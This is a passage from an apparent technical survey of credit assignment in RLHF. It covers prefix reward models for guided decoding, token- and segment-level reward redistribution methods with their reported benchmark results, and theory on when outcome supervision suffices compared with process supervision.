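where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the reward model returns zero for every unfinished response and the right score for every finished one. It fits the comparisons perfectly, yet the guidance has no effect until the last token. In the small example with a uniform reference policy, four of the nine two-segment prefixes can still lead to success. Even the strongest guidance therefore succeeds only 4/9 of the time, whereas a decoder that knew to open with a warning could always succeed.

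### Training on partial responses

To give partial scores a definite meaning, Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on prefixes as well. If annotators preferred one response to another, the first $i$ tokens of the preferred response count as preferred to the first $i$ tokens of the other, for each length $i$. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, they claim, the scores of two prefixes $p_1$ and $p_2$ satisfy

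$$\sigma\big(r(p_1) - r(p_2)\big) = P\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid y_1 \text{ starts with } p_1,\; y_2 \text{ starts with } p_2\big).$$

A partial score then measures how often responses in the data that start this way go on to win.

The equation can hold only approximately. Suppose annotators compare random pairs of the 27 responses. The log-odds that a response opening with a warning beats one opening with filler are 0.417, and the log-odds that filler beats an instruction are 0.103. If each prefix had a single score, a warning would beat an instruction with log-odds of 0.520, the sum of the two. The true figure is slightly higher, at 0.525. The proof assumes that a flexible network can match any set of probabilities, but averages of Bradley-Terry probabilities need not follow a Bradley-Terry model.

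Training the reward model on partial responses helped in some of the experiments. On summaries of Reddit posts, the method's outputs averaged 2.36 when scored by a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.41 for full training with PPO. ARGS is an earlier decoding method that uses a reward model trained only on whole responses. On a dialogue task, the method's advantage over ARGS was not statistically significant. On English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the average BLEU score from 31.7 to 29.4, while training on partial responses raised it to 33.2, though the margins of error overlap.

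### Scoring a prefix by its best completion

Under this training, a good prefix can receive a low score because most responses in the data continue it badly. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three comparisons. The best response wins its only comparison, but two poor responses with the same prefix lose the other two. The prefix all three share wins one comparison in three, so it scores lower than the rival prefix.

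They propose that a prefix should score as high as its best completion. In the token-level MDP this becomes a condition on single steps,

$$V(s) = \max_a V(s \text{ followed by } a),$$

because applying it repeatedly leads to the best finished response. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on whole responses and a squared penalty for violating this condition. The network scores every possible next token at once, so finding the maximum takes one pass.

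For the three possible openings in the small example, the scores have these meanings and values:

| Meaning of the partial score | W | F | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole responses only | any | any | any |
| Log-odds of winning, relative to I | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Chance of success under a uniform policy | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Score of the best completion | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, opening with filler scores as highly as opening with a warning because FWI succeeds, even though eight of the nine responses that open with filler fail. The maximum also includes tokens that never follow the prefix in the preference data, so a single overestimated ending can raise the score of every prefix that leads to it.

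Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix's value should not depend on the reference policy, because the aim is to improve on that policy. In their example, one prefix leads to scores of 6 or −6 with equal probability under the reference policy, and another always leads to 4. The second prefix has the higher average score, but the first has the higher maximum. Which criterion is right depends on how reliably the decoder can steer what follows. For the KL-penalised optimum, the right criterion is the soft value, which lies between the average and the maximum. The first prefix's soft value is 5.31 when $\beta = 1$ and 1.70 when $\beta = 10$, while the second's is always 4, so the second prefix is better when the penalty is strong enough.

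Reddit summaries generated using best-completion scores had an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 using the model trained on partial responses and 2.08 using DPO. Generation took 5 minutes instead of 31. The new method changed both the network's design and its training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the best-completion condition on quality.

### Predicting eventual success

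Gao and colleagues give partial scores another meaning, for tasks where a program can check the answer. They label every prefix of a sampled response with the response's final outcome, even if some steps were wrong. Over many samples, the model learns how often the policy that generated the responses succeeds from each prefix, as in the third row of the table. In practice, they average the log-ratio over the tokens so far and train with a margin between successes and failures, so the model produces a ranking score rather than a calibrated probability.

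With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, their scores and DPO's were about equally accurate at choosing the best of several complete answers, averaging 46.8% and 46.7%. Their scores did better on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the faulty step in a solution, reaching 45.6 against DPO's 42.4. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the ProcessBench gap was wider, at 39.1 against 27.8. These results fit the argument that comparisons of whole responses leave open how the total score is divided among steps. But the ProcessBench solutions also differed in format from the training data, which may account for part of the gap.

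### How repeated states tie rewards together

In control, the same state and action usually occur in many trajectories, so one reward contributes to many totals. The same is true in the small example if the state records only the position and the latest segment, which gives seven unfinished states and 21 rewards instead of 39. For instance, the reward for adding an instruction when the second segment is filler is part of the totals for WFI, FFI and IFI. Only seven dimensions remain free, one potential for each unfinished state, but these 21 rewards cannot reproduce the actual scores. Control researchers can narrow the possible rewards further by comparing clips that start and stop in different states, because the potentials at the two ends then no longer cancel.

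On the prefix tree, only the network can link rewards in this way, whereas a reward machine links them explicitly. The three-state machine for the small example has nine rewards, one for each combination of state and segment type. If the machine gives reward only on these transitions, unlimited comparisons determine all nine up to one common constant. Adding a constant to all nine changes every response's score equally, because every response has exactly three segments. For example, FFF and FFI differ only in the last step, so the difference between their scores is the difference between the rewards for filler and an instruction in the "nothing yet" state. Other pairs determine the remaining rewards in the same way.

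This precision depends on having the right machine. If the machine may also give reward when the response ends, reward can move between the transitions and the end, and the potentials of its three states become free again. A machine with the wrong states gives some responses the wrong total reward. Suppose we merge "decided" with "nothing yet", so that the machine's state no longer records whether it has read an instruction. FFF and FFI both score 0, so filler and an instruction must get the same reward in the merged state. FWI and IWI must then have equal totals, although only FWI succeeds. Enough comparisons would reveal the mistake, but a small dataset might not include a response like IWI.

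### Explicit and implicit reward models

With unlimited comparisons, a reward model with its own scoring layer and DPO's log-ratio would agree on every difference in reward between responses. With real data, they can disagree about responses that nobody has compared. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They call the first kind explicit and the second implicit.

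Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse than explicit ones because they must learn both. The policy can score every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, so if that probability starts out tiny, it can stay tiny. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit model picked out the valid cycle in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but never generated a valid cycle.

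Their own explanation is based on how one training step changes the score of a new response. In an explicit model with its internal representations held fixed, the score rises if the new response's representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. A paraphrase of the preferred response usually has a similar representation, so its score usually rises too. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Raising the probability of "wear gloves" can leave the score of "protect your hands" unchanged or even lower it.

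In the simplest case, each response is one token and the representations are fixed. Training then changes only the output weights of tokens in the training pairs. The difference in score between two unseen tokens stays at zero, so the implicit model ranks them no better than chance. An explicit model can still rank them correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad.

To test the effect on ordinary text, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four phrasings of agreement with a statement over four phrasings of disagreement. Both kinds of model always ranked these phrasings correctly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had systematically reversed their ranking of the paraphrases.

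Larger experiments used general chat data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were more accurate on new chat responses and on versions of them that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well or better.

On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences, a DPO-trained model averaged 55.4%, while four explicit reward models of similar size averaged between 61.9% and 70.0%. The models were trained on different data, so Razin and colleagues' matched experiments are better evidence that the form of the reward model makes a difference.

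## How one score is divided among tokens

Comparisons of whole responses don't determine how to divide the score among tokens, so developers can choose whichever division makes training easiest. Ordinary RLHF puts the whole score on the last token. Reward redistribution moves some of it to earlier tokens, so that a token that determines the outcome receives its reward immediately.

### From delayed rewards in control to prefix scores

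The idea comes from control, where a reward may arrive hundreds of steps after the action that caused it. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) moves such rewards to earlier steps. It uses a sequence-Markov decision process, in which the transitions and policies are Markovian but the reward can depend on the history (Li, Chang et al., 2024, *R3HF*). Two such processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They therefore have the same optimal policies.

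Many divisions are return-equivalent. RUDDER aims for one that makes the expected future return zero, as Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One way to do this is to reward each step with the change it causes in the expected final score.

In the small example, suppose the policy writes each segment with probability 1/3. The expected score is 2/9 at the start, 5/9 after an opening warning, and 1 once an instruction has followed. For the response WIF, three ways of dividing the score are:

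| Division | W | I | F | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-state reward machine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in expected score | 1/3 | 4/9 | 0 | 7/9 |

The last row sums to 7/9, which is 1 minus the starting value of 2/9. In the failed response WFF, the warning still receives 1/3, but the two pieces of filler receive −2/9 and −1/3. After an opening warning, the second segment receives 4/9 if it is an instruction and −2/9 if it is either of the two alternatives, so the possible rewards average zero.

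Because the later rewards average zero, an algorithm can ignore them and weight each segment by its own reward. The gradient estimate for the opening warning's logit still averages 0.11, but its standard deviation falls to 0.08, compared with 0.27 using the raw score as the weight and 0.22 after subtracting a constant baseline. This shortcut requires the current policy's values, which change as the policy learns.

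### Using the reward model's score of each prefix

Finding the expected score of every prefix would take many sampled continuations. Li and colleagues use a cheaper stand-in, the reward model itself. Its scoring layer can read the network's state at every token instead of only the last, and one pass through the network provides all these states. Their method, R3HF, then gives each token the change in score,

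$$\tilde r_t = r_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r_\theta(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

This is potential-based shaping. The potential $\Phi(s)$ is the reward model's score of the prefix $s$ while the response is unfinished, and zero once it has ended. Adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the usual rewards gives $\tilde r_t$ at every token. As with any such shaping, the total reward changes only by a constant for each prompt, which here is the reward model's score of the prompt alone. The two reward functions are therefore not strictly return-equivalent, as Li and colleagues point out, but they have the same optimal policies.

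These rewards depend on the previous prefix as well as the current one. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, an anonymous paper that presents the same method under the name RED, therefore calls them non-Markovian. But in the token-level MDP the previous prefix is the state, so the rewards are Markovian, and the theory of sequence-Markov processes is more general than text requires.

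The paper also proves that shaping leaves every token's advantage unchanged. With exact values, R3HF would therefore produce the same updates as ordinary RLHF, so any benefit has to come from better estimates. PPO calculates advantages from one-step errors in its value function $\hat V$, and with the new rewards, the error before the KL penalty is

$$\tilde r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t) = r_t + \big[\hat V + \Phi\big](s_{t+1}) - \big[\hat V + \Phi\big](s_t).$$

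This is the error that ordinary RLHF would have with $\hat V + \Phi$ as its value function. R3HF in effect gives the value function a first guess, so training only has to learn the correction. The guess is good if the scores of partial responses predict the final score. Training the reward model on whole responses does not guarantee this. A reward model that scored every unfinished response as zero would reduce R3HF to ordinary RLHF.

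If an algorithm without a value function credits each token $t$ with the sum of rewards from that token onwards, this sum equals the final score minus $\Phi(s_t)$, so the prefix score acts as a baseline. If the algorithm instead gives every token the response's total reward, the intermediate scores cancel and redistribution only shifts the total by a constant for each prompt.

### R3HF's results, and a later repetition

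Li and colleagues tested R3HF on LLaMA-7B, an early open model that is weak by current standards. They used Nectar, a set of chat prompts with ranked answers, and TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries used in many RLHF experiments. The reward-model columns below show scores from the same reward model that PPO and R3HF trained against, and GPT-4 was an outside judge. Wins and losses are against the model before preference training.

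| Data and method | Reward model: average score | Reward model: wins | GPT-4: wins | GPT-4: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, PPO | 1.12 | 76.9% | 37.5% | 38.0% |
| Nectar, R3HF | 3.90 | 92.7% | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| Nectar, DPO | 1.29 | 78.4% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| TL;DR, PPO | 1.88 | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.5% |
| TL;DR, R3HF | 2.84 | 92.2% | 65.5% | 32.5% |
| TL;DR, DPO | −0.65 | 20.5% | 64.5% | 33.0% |

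The reward-model scores are a poor measure of quality, as DPO's summaries show. The reward model scored them well below the starting model's summaries, but GPT-4 rated them almost as highly as R3HF's. GPT-4's ratings confirmed a large gain for R3HF over PPO on Nectar and a smaller one on TL;DR. On a third task, which combined helpfulness and safety, R3HF raised the win rates judged by GPT-4 by only 1 and 2.5 points over two PPO baselines.

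The RED experiments added a stronger base model, Llama 3 8B, and there GPT-4 saw almost no benefit. On Nectar, redistribution raised PPO's wins from 38.0% to 44.5%, but it raised the losses by nearly as much, from 25.5% to 31.5%. On TL;DR, wins went from 79.0% to 78.5% and losses from 19.5% to 21.5%. The training reward model nevertheless reported more wins on both datasets. (Its average scores for Llama 3 are identical to the last digit on the two datasets, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

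Twenty people also answered a ten-question survey about the outputs. They chose RED's answer as the best of three 42.0% of the time on Nectar and 46.5% on TL;DR, compared with 23.5% and 36.5% for PPO's. This is useful evidence from outside the training loop, but ten questions cover very few prompts. RED also moved the policy further from the reference model than PPO did in the same number of steps, so some of its higher reward may come from optimising the same score faster. Faster optimisation would also make the reward model's errors matter sooner.

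### Credit that depends on later tokens

Keeping the total unchanged does not make every division safe. Suppose the redistributed rewards $\tilde r_1, \dots, \tilde r_T$ add up to the response's score. Weighting every token by the full sum gives the correct average gradient, as the bandit view showed. To reduce noise, most step-by-step algorithms weight token $t$ only by the rewards from $t$ onwards. For each earlier step $k < t$, this removes the term

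$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r_k \,\nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)\big].$$

If $\tilde r_k$ depends only on the prefix up to token $k$, it is already fixed when the policy chooses $y_t$. Since $\nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ averages to zero over that choice, the removed term does too. If $\tilde r_k$ depends on $y_t$ or anything after it, it can be correlated with $\nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$, and removing the term can bias the gradient.

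Two tokens are enough to show this. Let each be 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and let the score equal the second token, $y_2$. The policy has one logit for the second token, and the correct average gradient for it is 1/4. The divisions below all have the right total:

| Reward for the first token | Reward for the second token | Average gradient for the second token |
|---|---|---|
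| $0$ | $y_2$ | 1/4 |
| $y_2/2$ | $y_2/2$ | 1/8 |
| $y_2$ | $0$ | 0 |
| $2y_2$ | $-y_2$ | −1/4 |

In the third row, the first token gets all the credit. The second token gets no gradient, although it alone determines the score, and the first token's gradient averages zero, so the policy learns nothing. A perfect value function would not fix this, because it predicts the redistributed rewards still to come, and these are always zero after the first token. In the last row, training makes the successful token less likely. Each policy's expected return is still the same under all four divisions.

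The bias here comes from rewards that depend on later tokens, not from dependence on earlier ones, which is the usual concern about non-Markovian rewards. R3HF avoids this bias because each reward uses only the prefix and the token that extends it. The three divisions of WIF also avoid it.

Spreading the final score evenly over the response gives later tokens too little weight. In a response of fixed length $T$, token $t$ keeps only $(T-t+1)/T$ of its proper weight, so the last of 100 tokens keeps 1%. The KL penalty on that token stays at full strength, which holds the ends of responses close to the reference policy. Li and colleagues found that an even spread did worse than putting the score at the end. They attributed this to the loss of information about which tokens matter, but the reduced weight on later tokens may also contribute.

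### Attention-based credit

Chan and colleagues divide the score according to the reward model's attention weights. A transformer computes its state at each token as a weighted mixture of information from the tokens it can read, and the weights indicate which of them it draws on. Chan and colleagues take the weights from the last layer at the point where the model produces its score, average them over the layer's attention heads, and rescale them to sum to 1 over the response. If $\alpha_t$ is the resulting weight on token $t$, the rewards are

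$$\tilde r_t = b\,\alpha_t\, r_\theta(x,y) \;+\; \begin{cases}(1-b)\,r_\theta(x,y) & \text{at the last token,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $b$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the score to redistribute. The method needs almost no extra computation. Since the attention weights are never negative, all the redistributed rewards have the same sign as the final score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the good and bad parts of a response therefore get credit of the same kind.

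The paper claims that the method is potential-based shaping, with the potential equal to the final score times the attention on the tokens so far. But a potential has to be a function of the prefix, while the final score and the attention weights both depend on the finished response. The paper's notation assumes greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks its most probable token, so the prefix determines the rest of the response. PPO, however, learns by sampling other tokens too. When the policy picks one of these, the ending can change, and the potentials before and after that token then refer to different final scores, so their difference is no longer the reward that the method gives.

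The division preserves the total, so the optimal policies are the same, but it fails the test for an unbiased gradient. Suppose the same prefix has two possible last tokens, one leading to a score of 1 with an attention weight of 0.2, and the other to a score of 0.5 with a weight of 0.6. With $b = 1$, the tokens receive rewards of 0.2 and 0.3, so the update favours the worse token. Leaving more than a sixth of the score at the end would restore the right order in this case.

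The method trained well even with $b = 1$. It raised the average reward over training from 7.21 to 8.32 for GPT-2 learning to write positive film reviews, and from 5.78 to 6.55 for a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model learning dialogue. On summaries, the scores of 9.03 and 9.18 had overlapping margins of error. All these figures measure the same reward that training optimised. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate automatic benchmark, the attention-based dialogue model won 69% of comparisons with the ordinary one.

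Spreading the reward evenly also reached 6.44 in dialogue, most of the way from 5.78 to 6.55, so much of that gain may come from giving rewards early rather than from identifying which tokens matter. The film-review experiments fit this explanation. When Chan and colleagues forced longer reviews, runs with the reward at the end became unstable and often failed, while every method that rewarded each token stayed stable.

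The RED experiments compared attention-based credit with PPO on other models and data, with mixed results. For Llama 3 on Nectar, GPT-4 judged that attention-based credit lost to the starting model more often than it won (52.5% to 28.0%), while ordinary PPO won more often than it lost. For the older LLaMA on TL;DR, attention-based credit won 60.5% of comparisons and PPO won 56.5%.

### Reinforced Token Optimization

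Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the method of *DPO Meets PPO*, takes its token rewards from a separate model trained with DPO. The reward at each token is

$$\tilde r_t = \beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

with a reward model's score of the whole response added at the last token. The DPO model stays fixed during this stage, so its log-ratio depends only on the prefix and the next token and passes the test. Unlike R3HF, RTO also changes the total, because the DPO log-ratios add up to a second reward for the whole response.

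The experiments used Llama 3 8B and two benchmarks with language-model judges, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of the extra reward, the researchers moved the same token rewards to later positions. They also tried a version called RS-PPO, which subtracts the DPO total at the last token so that the log-ratios act only as shaping. The win rates, adjusted for length or style, were:

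| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO, reward at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Same rewards, moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| Same rewards, moved to the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO, log-ratios as shaping only | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The RTO variants in the second, third and fourth rows give any response the same total reward, so they differ only because of when the reward is given. RS-PPO's results show that most of the gain did not require the second reward. These comparisons are more informative than the one with ordinary PPO, because PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model while RTO used a 1-billion-parameter one together with the DPO model. On AlpacaEval 2, RTO matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

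RTO also scored higher than DPO, which reached 17.4 and 13.2. So using the log-ratios to guide PPO worked better than using the DPO model as the final policy. When the log-ratios are used for shaping, they only have to make the values easier to estimate.

### Rewards for segments of text

A token may be only a fragment of a word, and its contribution may be unclear until the word is complete. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* therefore gives rewards to short stretches of text. A new segment begins wherever the fine-tuned model is very uncertain about the next token (entropy above 1.75). Tokens in the middle of a phrase are usually easier to predict, so the segments tend to be meaningful units.

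The reward model learns from the usual comparisons of whole responses, but it scores each segment and uses the average as the response's score in the Bradley-Terry model. The method trains a new reward model, where R3HF and attention-based credit divide the score of an existing one. On AlpacaEval 2, with the win rate adjusted for length, the results after PPO were:

| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini | Phi3.1-mini | Llama 3 8B |
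|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | not compared | not compared |
| Token | 27.8 | 22.5 | 23.8 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 26.2 | 25.1 |

Segment rewards also did best on Arena-Hard for all three models, beating whole-response rewards by 2.7 points on Phi3-mini and by 9.0 and 11.7 points on the other two. Token rewards did worse than whole-response rewards on Phi3-mini, scoring 27.2 against 31.3.

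Much of the gain depends on how the rewards are scaled. PPO implementations usually subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation. For segments, the researchers estimated both as functions of the segment's relative position in the response. Without scaling, the Phi3-mini result on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 31.1 to 19.6, close to the model's 18.9 before PPO. Using a single average and standard deviation for all positions gave 17.3 or 20.3, depending on which rewards they were calculated from.

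This may be partly because the reward model learns from average segment rewards, whereas PPO maximises their sum. Three segments worth 0.5 each have a higher average than six worth 0.4, but a lower sum (1.5 against 2.4). Once the typical reward at each position is subtracted, an ordinary segment adds little to the sum.

The scaling also breaks the rule about later tokens, because a segment's relative position depends on how many segments the finished response has. Continuing the response therefore changes the rewards of earlier segments. A further step splits each segment's reward evenly among its tokens, so early tokens get rewards that depend on the rest of the segment. The last token in a ten-token segment gets only a tenth of that segment's reward. Segments are short, so this distortion is local, unlike the distortion from spreading the reward evenly over the whole response.

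Segment-level training also failed when its rewards came from an ordinary sequence-level reward model. The Phi3-mini result fell to 14.4, and the average answer shrank from 2,164 characters to 691. One possible cause is rewarding segments with raw prefix scores instead of changes in score. The total reward would then be the sum of the prefix scores, and if most were negative, stopping early would raise the total.

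### Multiplying one advantage by token weights

Some methods calculate a single advantage $A$ for the whole response and multiply it by a weight $w_t$ for each token. Since they do not add up later rewards, the test above does not apply directly, and the question is how the weights change the average update

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

A positive weight that depends only on the prefix before the token changes the size of the update at that prefix but not its direction. A weight that depends on the chosen token or later ones can change the direction. In the earlier example, the two possible last tokens have scores of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.2 and 0.6. If the average score for the prompt is 0.2 and serves as the baseline, their advantages are 0.8 and 0.3. The weighted values are then 0.16 and 0.18, so the update reinforces the worse token more. If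 the baseline were instead 0.75, the average of the two scores when both tokens are equally likely, the advantages would have opposite signs and the better token would gain. So when weights depend on the token, subtracting a constant baseline can change which token the update favors.

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use weights to divide the score among sentences, and then to divide each sentence's share among its tokens. They argue that people judge responses by sentences or other meaningful units, and that dividing a noisy score into very small pieces can amplify the noise.

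To measure a sentence's influence, they replace it with alternative versions and record the change in the reward model's score and in the sentence's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. A regression then finds the direction in embedding space along which the score changes most. This gives each sentence an influence vector $v_i$. The sentences' shares come from a rule based on Nash bargaining, which looks for positive coefficients $\beta_i$ such that

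$$u_i = \Big\langle v_i, \sum_j \beta_j v_j\Big\rangle, \qquad u_i\beta_i = 1,$$

and gives sentence $i$ the fraction $u_i/\sum_j u_j$ of the score. If the influence vectors are at right angles, $u_i = \beta_i\|v_i\|^2$, so $u_i$ equals the length of $v_i$. Two sentences with influence vectors of length 3 and 1 would then get three quarters and one quarter of the score.

A small network then assigns positive weights to the tokens in each sentence, so that each sentence's weights sum to 1. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a division of the reward, but their implementation uses it to scale the advantage of the whole response inside PPO, and limits the amount of scaling.

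Every share has the same sign as the total score, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge for attention. The length of an influence vector also doesn't show whether the original sentence was better or worse than its replacements. A sentence that considerably lowers the score of an otherwise good response can therefore get a large positive share. Because the weights depend on the whole response, they can also reverse the direction of an update, as in the example of the two last tokens. Chen and colleagues claim better stability and robustness, with preference results that are "competitive" with those of other credit methods. Stability is a reasonable goal, but it would not show that the sentences with the largest shares contributed most to the score.

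The argument against very fine rewards has only partial support in other work. RTO did better with rewards at every token than with rewards at the end of each sentence. In the segment experiments, sentence rewards did worse than token rewards on AlpacaEval 2 but better on Arena-Hard. The best unit size probably depends on where the rewards come from and how they are scaled.

### What a token's credit measures

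The number of methods has grown quickly. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, found 56 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 whose main contribution was a new way of assigning credit in reinforcement learning for language models. Of these, 21 concern reasoning, 31 concern agents that use tools or act over several turns, or a mixture of settings, and 4 concern several agents working together. The count has no separate category for chat models trained on preferences. Of 42 papers Zhang read more closely, 32 proposed mechanisms for tasks where intermediate steps are hard to check.

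Zhang does not rank the methods, because their experiments differ too much. For example, the RTO and segment-reward experiments both began with a version of Llama 3 8B that Dong and colleagues had fine-tuned, though perhaps not the same one, and both used the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model scored 13.2 in the RTO experiments and 16.3 in the segment experiments. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the 1.3-point advantage of segment rewards over token rewards on the same base model. Outside judges support each method's main gains over PPO in its own experiments, but their judgments cannot establish which method is better.

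The methods also differ in what they measure as credit. Zhang proposes stating the comparison explicitly. One restores the situation before a token, tries the actual token and a reference token, lets the same policy write the rest in both cases, and compares the average final scores. The result depends on the reference. In WIF, the instruction after the warning raises the expected score by 4/9 compared with the policy's usual mix of choices, but by 2/3 compared with filler. Attention weights, DPO log-ratios and prefix scores do not measure either quantity directly. Zhang regards them as proxies until someone checks them against actual continuations.

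Such checks are possible for text because anyone can return to a prefix and write a different ending, although Zhang notes that feeding the text back into the model does not exactly restore its earlier internal state and can add noise. The main obstacle is compute, since sampling four continuations from every prefix of a 500-token response generates about as many tokens as 1,000 full responses. Researchers could still do this for a small sample of responses to see how often a credit signal that needs less compute has the right sign.

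## How much data one score per response needs

Besides redistributing a single label, a developer could collect more labels. Outcome supervision gives each response one label, such as a score or the correctness of its final answer, while process supervision gives each step its own label. Step labels are expensive because somebody has to judge every step, so they are worth collecting only if they save a lot of data.

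*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early evidence for step-level scores. People judged each step of model-written maths solutions, and a reward model trained on these judgements picked out correct solutions better than one trained on final answers. Later work made the case less clear. DeepSeek trained R1 largely on outcomes, and several groups replaced the human judges by sampling continuations from a partial solution and counting how many succeeded.

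### When totals are enough

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder than learning from per-step rewards. They study offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of $n$ trajectories, each $H$ steps long, collected by a data policy $\mu$. Process supervision gives the learner the reward $r(s_h,a_h)$ at every step, while outcome supervision gives only the sum of these rewards.

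The answer depends on how well the data cover the policy $\pi$ that the learner wants to evaluate. One can measure coverage on single steps or on whole trajectories $\tau$:

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\mu}(\tau)}.$$

$d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $d^{\pi}(\tau)$ is the probability of the whole trajectory. Many trajectories can pass through the same state and action, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{traj}}$ and can be exponentially smaller. Before this work, the natural analysis of outcome supervision used $C_{\text{traj}}$, which made outcome supervision look far harder than process supervision.

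Jia and colleagues fit step rewards $\hat r$ by least squares, so that their sums match the observed totals. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $J_{\hat r}$ is its estimate, $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. The learner can then fill in the missing step rewards and run any offline algorithm designed for process supervision. Outcome supervision therefore costs at most a polynomial factor in $H$ more.

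The theorem assumes that the true reward is Markovian and belongs to $\mathcal R$, and that total rewards lie between 0 and 1. The data policy must also be Markovian, choosing actions from the current state alone. If the learner picks a policy after fitting the reward, the bound has to use the worst coverage of any policy the learner might pick. Pessimistic algorithms, which evaluate each policy using an unfavourable reward that still fits the data, need good coverage of only the best policy.

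### Why the errors cannot hide

Let $f = \hat r - r$ be the error in the fitted reward. The regression makes the sum of the errors over each trajectory small on the data, but an error of +0.5 early in a trajectory could cancel one of −0.5 later. A new policy might follow the same opening with a different ending, and the errors would no longer cancel.

The Markov property limits this. Suppose many trajectories in the data pass through a state $s$. Given $s$, the steps before it and the steps after it are independent, so

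$$\text{Var}\big(f_{\text{before}} + f_{\text{after}} \mid s\big) = \text{Var}\big(f_{\text{before}} \mid s\big) + \text{Var}\big(f_{\text{after}} \mid s\big).$$

If the sum on the left is small, both terms on the right are small. Almost every route into $s$ has therefore accumulated the same error, $g(s)$, and almost every route out adds $-g(s)$. The error on a single step is close to $g(s') - g(s)$, which has the form of potential-based shaping and cancels along any path through such states. The states where this fails must be rare in the data, and $\pi$ visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as they appear there.

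Jia and colleagues turn this argument into a lemma, which states that, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \;\lesssim\; H^3\, C_{\text{sa}}\; \mathbb E_{\mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

The learner therefore needs only the right totals, not the true step rewards.

### Comparisons and automatic step labels

The same lemma covers comparisons of whole trajectories under the Bradley-Terry model. If total rewards lie between 0 and $V$, the error bound gains a factor of $V e^{2V}$. Raising $V$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the bound on the number of comparisons by about 27,000. When annotators almost always agree, it is hard to estimate from their choices how far apart the two total rewards are. Jia and colleagues regard this exponential factor as inherent in the Bradley-Terry model.

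They prove a similar bound for DPO, assuming deterministic transitions and a policy class that contains the KL-penalised optimum. They also assume that every policy in the class gives each trajectory a log-probability within $V/\beta$ of the reference policy's. This last assumption limits $C_{\text{traj}}$ to $e^{V/\beta}$, but with $V = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ that limit is about 22,000, so a small $C_{\text{sa}}$ can still improve the bound greatly.

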